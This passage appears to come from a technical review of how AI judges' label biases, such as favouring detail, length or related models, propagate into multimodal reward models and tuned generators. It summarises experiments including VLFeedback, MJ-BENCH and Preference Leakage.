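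This is an illustration, not an experimental result, and it assumes the benchmark's mix of pairs. If detail were misleading in half the pairs, the weight would be 0 with human labels and 1.36 with GPT-4o's.

A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels can favour detailed false answers even if it is able to recognise false details. Suppose that whenever people preferred the less informative answer, the other one contained a false detail. The model would then learn a bonus of 1.76 for detail and a penalty of only 0.73 for falsehood, so it would score a detailed false answer above a plain true one. A model trained on human labels with random errors in 10 per cent of them would learn a bonus of 2.20 and a penalty of 4.39, so it would score the true answer higher. These weights don't depend on how often detail is misleading.

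Direct preference optimisation would pass the preference for detailed answers on to the model. At its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its reference copy. If the reference copy gives the detailed answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the weight $w$ from human labels raises that share to 82 per cent, and the weight from GPT-4o's labels raises it to 95 per cent.

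### Training on deliberately biased labels

An experiment in *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing systematic label error directly. The researchers collected answers from 12 models to about 82,000 instructions about images and had GPT-4V rate them. They then used direct preference optimisation to tune Qwen-VL-Chat, an early open model, on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they tuned the same model on labels from each of two crude rules, one that always marked the longest answer as chosen and one that always marked GPT-4V's own answer.

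| Labels used in training | Perception score (MME) | Combined skills (MM-Vet) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4V's ratings | 1539.6 | 49.9 |
| Longest answer wins | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4V's answer wins | 1210.0 | 45.9 |

Training on labels based purely on length made the model worse at perceiving images but slightly raised its score on MM-Vet, which uses free-form answers. A developer who ran only MM-Vet would have missed the harm.

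The result for GPT-4V's answers is more surprising, because they were usually good. GPT-4V rated its own answers 4.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 for the next best model's. Training the model to imitate GPT-4V's answers raised its perception score to 1582.5, so the answers themselves were not harmful. One possible explanation is that a label based only on the author teaches the model to copy what is distinctive about that author's style, whether or not the image supports the answer.

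Both rules are far cruder than a real judge, which favours length only some of the time. The experiment shows that systematic error can damage the trained model, but not how much damage a typical judge's bias does. It also does not show that GPT-4V's ratings were free of bias, because it compared them with these rules and not with human labels.

### Reward models that learn to ignore the image

Reliance on text can also arise in the reward model itself. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets of answers about images, starting from InternVL2-8B, an open model. They removed the images during training, testing or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new pairs from the same dataset.

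| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A reward model that never received images was on average only 1.2 points less accurate than one that always did, so something in the text was enough to identify the chosen answer.

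The shortcut was less accurate on other datasets, with average accuracy falling from 91.4 per cent on pairs from the training dataset to 68.1 per cent on pairs from the other two. The next table gives the accuracy of the ordinary reward models, which had images throughout.

| Trained on | Source of the preferences | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
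| VLFeedback | GPT-4V rated the answers | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | Researchers inserted errors into good answers | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | People corrected models' errors | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Reward models trained on POVID, where no judge chose the preferred responses, and on RLHF-V, where people supplied the corrections, generalised worse than the one trained on VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled. VLFeedback kept its advantage when the researchers cut it to 3,000 instructions, so its size doesn't explain the difference. A reward model can therefore learn a text-only shortcut without a biased judge, because any method of building pairs can leave patterns in the wording. In POVID, for instance, inserting an error often added description that the question had not asked for, so the reward model learned to score extra description lower.

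Length was part of the shortcut, but some datasets favoured longer answers and others shorter ones. The chosen answer was the longer one in 31.5 per cent of POVID pairs, 59.8 per cent of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8 per cent of RLHF-V pairs. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, reward models trained without images lost only a little accuracy, so these models must have been using other features too. Zhang and colleagues found that dividing each reward by the logarithm of the answer's length brought no improvement, which suggests that a simple correction for length is not enough.

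To measure how much the shortcuts mattered, Li, Wen and colleagues split each unfamiliar dataset into pairs that a text-only reward model judged correctly and pairs it misjudged. The ordinary reward model was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group. Some of that gap would appear even without a shared shortcut, because pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. But in some cases the gap was as large as 57.5 points, which difficulty alone is unlikely to explain.

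#### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Their correction trains two copies of the reward model together, one with images and one without. It multiplies the main copy's loss on each pair by

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the copy with images and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss of the text-only copy. If the main copy's loss is 0.4 and the text-only copy's is 0.1, the pair gets a weight of 0.2. If the text-only copy's loss is 1.6, the weight is 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that text can't settle. The developer discards the text-only copy afterwards, so using the reward model costs no more than before.

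Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, while accuracy on the training dataset fell only from 91.4 to 90.2. The method should also reduce the influence of a judge that labels from the text, because a text-only copy could easily predict many of that judge's wrong labels. But it can't correct wrong labels, and the researchers did not test it on labels with a known bias.

Text-only training data can help a multimodal reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on text preferences from UltraFeedback, and it averaged 71.5 per cent on three multimodal benchmarks. A model trained on MMPR, a set of about 2 million multimodal pairs, averaged 64.0 per cent. But on pairs that test for invented details, the text-trained model scored 62.6 per cent and the MMPR-trained model scored 95.5. A model can therefore have a good average on such benchmarks and still be poor at checking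 answers against an image.

### Judge labels compared with human labels

The experiments so far don't show whether a judge's labels are worse than human ones. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a reward model for generated images on 1.2 million preferences from GPT-4V. Its accuracy in predicting human preferences averaged 70.5 per cent across three datasets. ImageReward, which has the same architecture but was trained on human labels, averaged 66.3 per cent, and HPS v2, the best reward model trained on human labels, averaged 71.3 per cent.

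The judge's labels were evidently good enough to train a competitive reward model, but the GPT-4V dataset was almost nine times as large as ImageReward's, so its labels may not have been as good as human ones. Wu and colleagues also tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on their dataset and on three human-labelled ones. These datasets also differ in prompts, images and size, so any difference between the tuned generators could have several causes.

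Li, Xie and colleagues report that GPT-4V's labels improved their model more than the human-labelled RLHF-V dataset did. That comparison has the same weakness, because the two datasets differ in much more than who labelled them. RLHF-V's annotators corrected errors in answers, while GPT-4V rated complete answers from several models.

#### Image generators tuned by six judges

In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen and colleagues tuned six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by direct preference optimisation, each with feedback from a different judge. People then ranked the six tuned models' images for 100 prompts in each category. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 and all the judges.

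The table lists each judge's accuracy on the benchmark, excluding ties, and the average rank that people gave the generator tuned with that judge's feedback. A lower rank is better.

| Judge | Accuracy, fit to prompt (%) | Human rank, fit to prompt | Accuracy, safety (%) | Human rank, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 70.1 | 2.35 | 41.3 | 2.39 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0 | 2.54 | 95.1 | 1.64 |
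| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 67.6 | 3.05 | 60.0 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4V | 67.0 | 2.68 | 97.6 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 2.50 | 100.0 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9 | 2.62 | 78.9 | 2.10 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the human rankings largely follow the benchmark results. The table supports this for safety, where the correlation between accuracy and rank is −0.89, but not for fit to the prompt, where it is −0.03. The safety correlation weakens to −0.34 if ties count as errors. All of these figures are imprecise because they are based on only six judges.

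The generator trained on InternVL's labels came last on fit to the prompt. InternVL was also the judge that strongly favoured the first image in the swap test, so position bias may have spoiled its labels, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The generator that people liked best for fit to the prompt learned from HPS-v2.1, a small scoring model trained on human preferences, which is the closest the study comes to including human labels.

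The training method could matter more than the choice of judge. When Chen and colleagues replaced direct preference optimisation with a reinforcement learning method, the average rank of the generator tuned on feedback from Claude 3 Opus worsened from 3.00 to 5.17, while the rank of the one tuned on feedback from GPT-4o barely changed, from 2.20 to 2.28.

The contrast between safety and fit to the prompt may arise because judges label obvious harm more reliably than overall preference. In *SafeSora* (2024), GPT-4o compared still frames from pairs of generated videos. It agreed well with crowdworkers about which content was harmful but had difficulty matching their preferences. The same judge could therefore give a dataset fairly accurate safety labels but unreliable quality labels.

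### Choosing the best of several outputs

Best-of-N selection is a way to see the effects of a judge's preferences with less compute than training. A model produces several outputs for one prompt, and a judge or reward model picks one. This shifts outputs towards the judge's preferences without changing the model's weights.

Hu and colleagues had seven judges choose among eight candidates in a knockout tournament. When GPT-5 chose, the image generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73 to 79 per cent, and GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, rose from 32 to 45 per cent.

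The strong correlation described earlier between judges' accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the quality of their picks supports the common assumption that a more accurate judge would produce better training data, but doesn't test it. The seven judges also differed greatly in general ability, so we can infer little from the correlation about any particular bias. Selection can also magnify a bias. If lengths follow a bell curve, a judge that always picks the longest of eight answers will pick one that is, on average, 1.4 standard deviations longer than the mean.

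Li, Wen and colleagues found that using a reward model to select answers can make results worse. Each of their reward models picked one of 64 answers generated by InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 |
| Trained on VLFeedback | 49.0 | 80.5 |
| Trained on VLFeedback, with the correction | 50.2 | 84.7 |
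| Trained on POVID | 46.7 | 69.6 |
| Trained on POVID, with the correction | 47.3 | 73.8 |
| Trained on RLHF-V | 39.9 | 73.1 |
| Trained on RLHF-V, with the correction | 44.5 | 79.6 |

The reward model trained on RLHF-V chose answers that scored 3.5 points lower on MM-Vet than answers chosen without it. With the correction for text-only shortcuts, its choices scored slightly above the baseline. GPT-4o's preferences may have influenced these scores, and it could favor the reward model that learned from GPT-4V, an earlier model from the same company.

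### When the judge also grades the trained model

A model that has learned a judge's preferences will score higher with that judge than with any other evaluator. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in text models. They describe three possible relationships between the judge and the model that supplies the training data: the two are the same model, one learned from the other, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

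GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers compare the students in pairs. Suppose student A wins a share $a$ of comparisons when its own teacher judges and a share $b$ when the other student's teacher judges. If there are no ties, their preference leakage score works out as

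$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b} + \frac{a-b}{2-a-b}\right)$$

When the two students are about equally good, the score is close to $a-b$. For example, a score of 24 per cent would mean that A wins 62 per cent of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38 per cent when the other teacher is.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 per cent when the student was Mistral-7B and 27.9 per cent when it was Qwen-2.5-14B. For Llama and Gemini, the scores with the same two students were 16.4 and 21.9 per cent. For GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero, at −0.1 and 1.7 per cent, so the effect doesn't occur with every pair of models. The next table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini changed with the relationship and the training method when the student was Mistral-7B.

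| Relationship between data source and judge | Training method | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Imitating answers | 23.6 |
| Data source had learned from the judge | Imitating answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | Imitating answers | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | Imitating answers | 2.8 |
| Same model | Direct preference optimisation | 5.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to preference data, because there the teacher only chose between two answers. The effect was 7.7 per cent on one set of questions and 2.7 per cent on the other, much smaller than when students imitated the teacher's own writing. Sampling error alone could easily produce the second figure. This is only modest evidence that models trained on a judge's choices pick up its preferences.

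The main experiment had no human ratings, so a disagreement between two teachers could not show which one was biased. A later test used human ratings to check GPT-4's choices between answers from models that had learned from GPT models, such as Vicuna, and answers from unrelated models. GPT-4 was 17.8 points more likely to wrongly prefer the related model's answer than to wrongly reject it. An adjustment based on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

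The judges could not reliably identify their own students' writing, so their bias towards those students did not depend on recognising them. Style seems to be part of the cause. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and removing their formatting had a similar effect. Hiding which model wrote each answer therefore won't fix the problem, because the style remains.

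### The missing test for any-to-any models

Ji and colleagues trained models across several media, but their evaluation can't distinguish better outputs from outputs that match the judge's preferences. They trained a model to write feedback, used it to create preference pairs, and tuned other models on those pairs. GPT-4o then graded the results for text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded answers about video and audio. Each judge had also helped label the original dataset for the same media it graded. If the tuned models had learned these judges' preferences, their win rates would have risen even if people would have noticed no improvement.

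No study appears to have trained the same any-to-any model once on judge labels and once on human labels for the same pairs, so the likely effects have to be inferred from the judges' known biases. A model trained on labels from a judge that favours added text might start writing the user's request onto its images, and one trained on labels from a judge that favours loud clips might produce louder speech. It is also unclear whether a preference learned in one medium would spread to another. For example, training a model to give more detailed text answers could make its images more cluttered if both depend on the same network, or it could leave them unchanged.

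A direct test would need three copies of one model. The first would train on human labels, the second on a judge's labels for the same pairs, and the third on the human labels with enough random errors to match the judge's accuracy. People who didn't know which copy was which would compare the outputs. If the second copy did worse than the third, the direction of the judge's errors, and not just their number, would have harmed the model.
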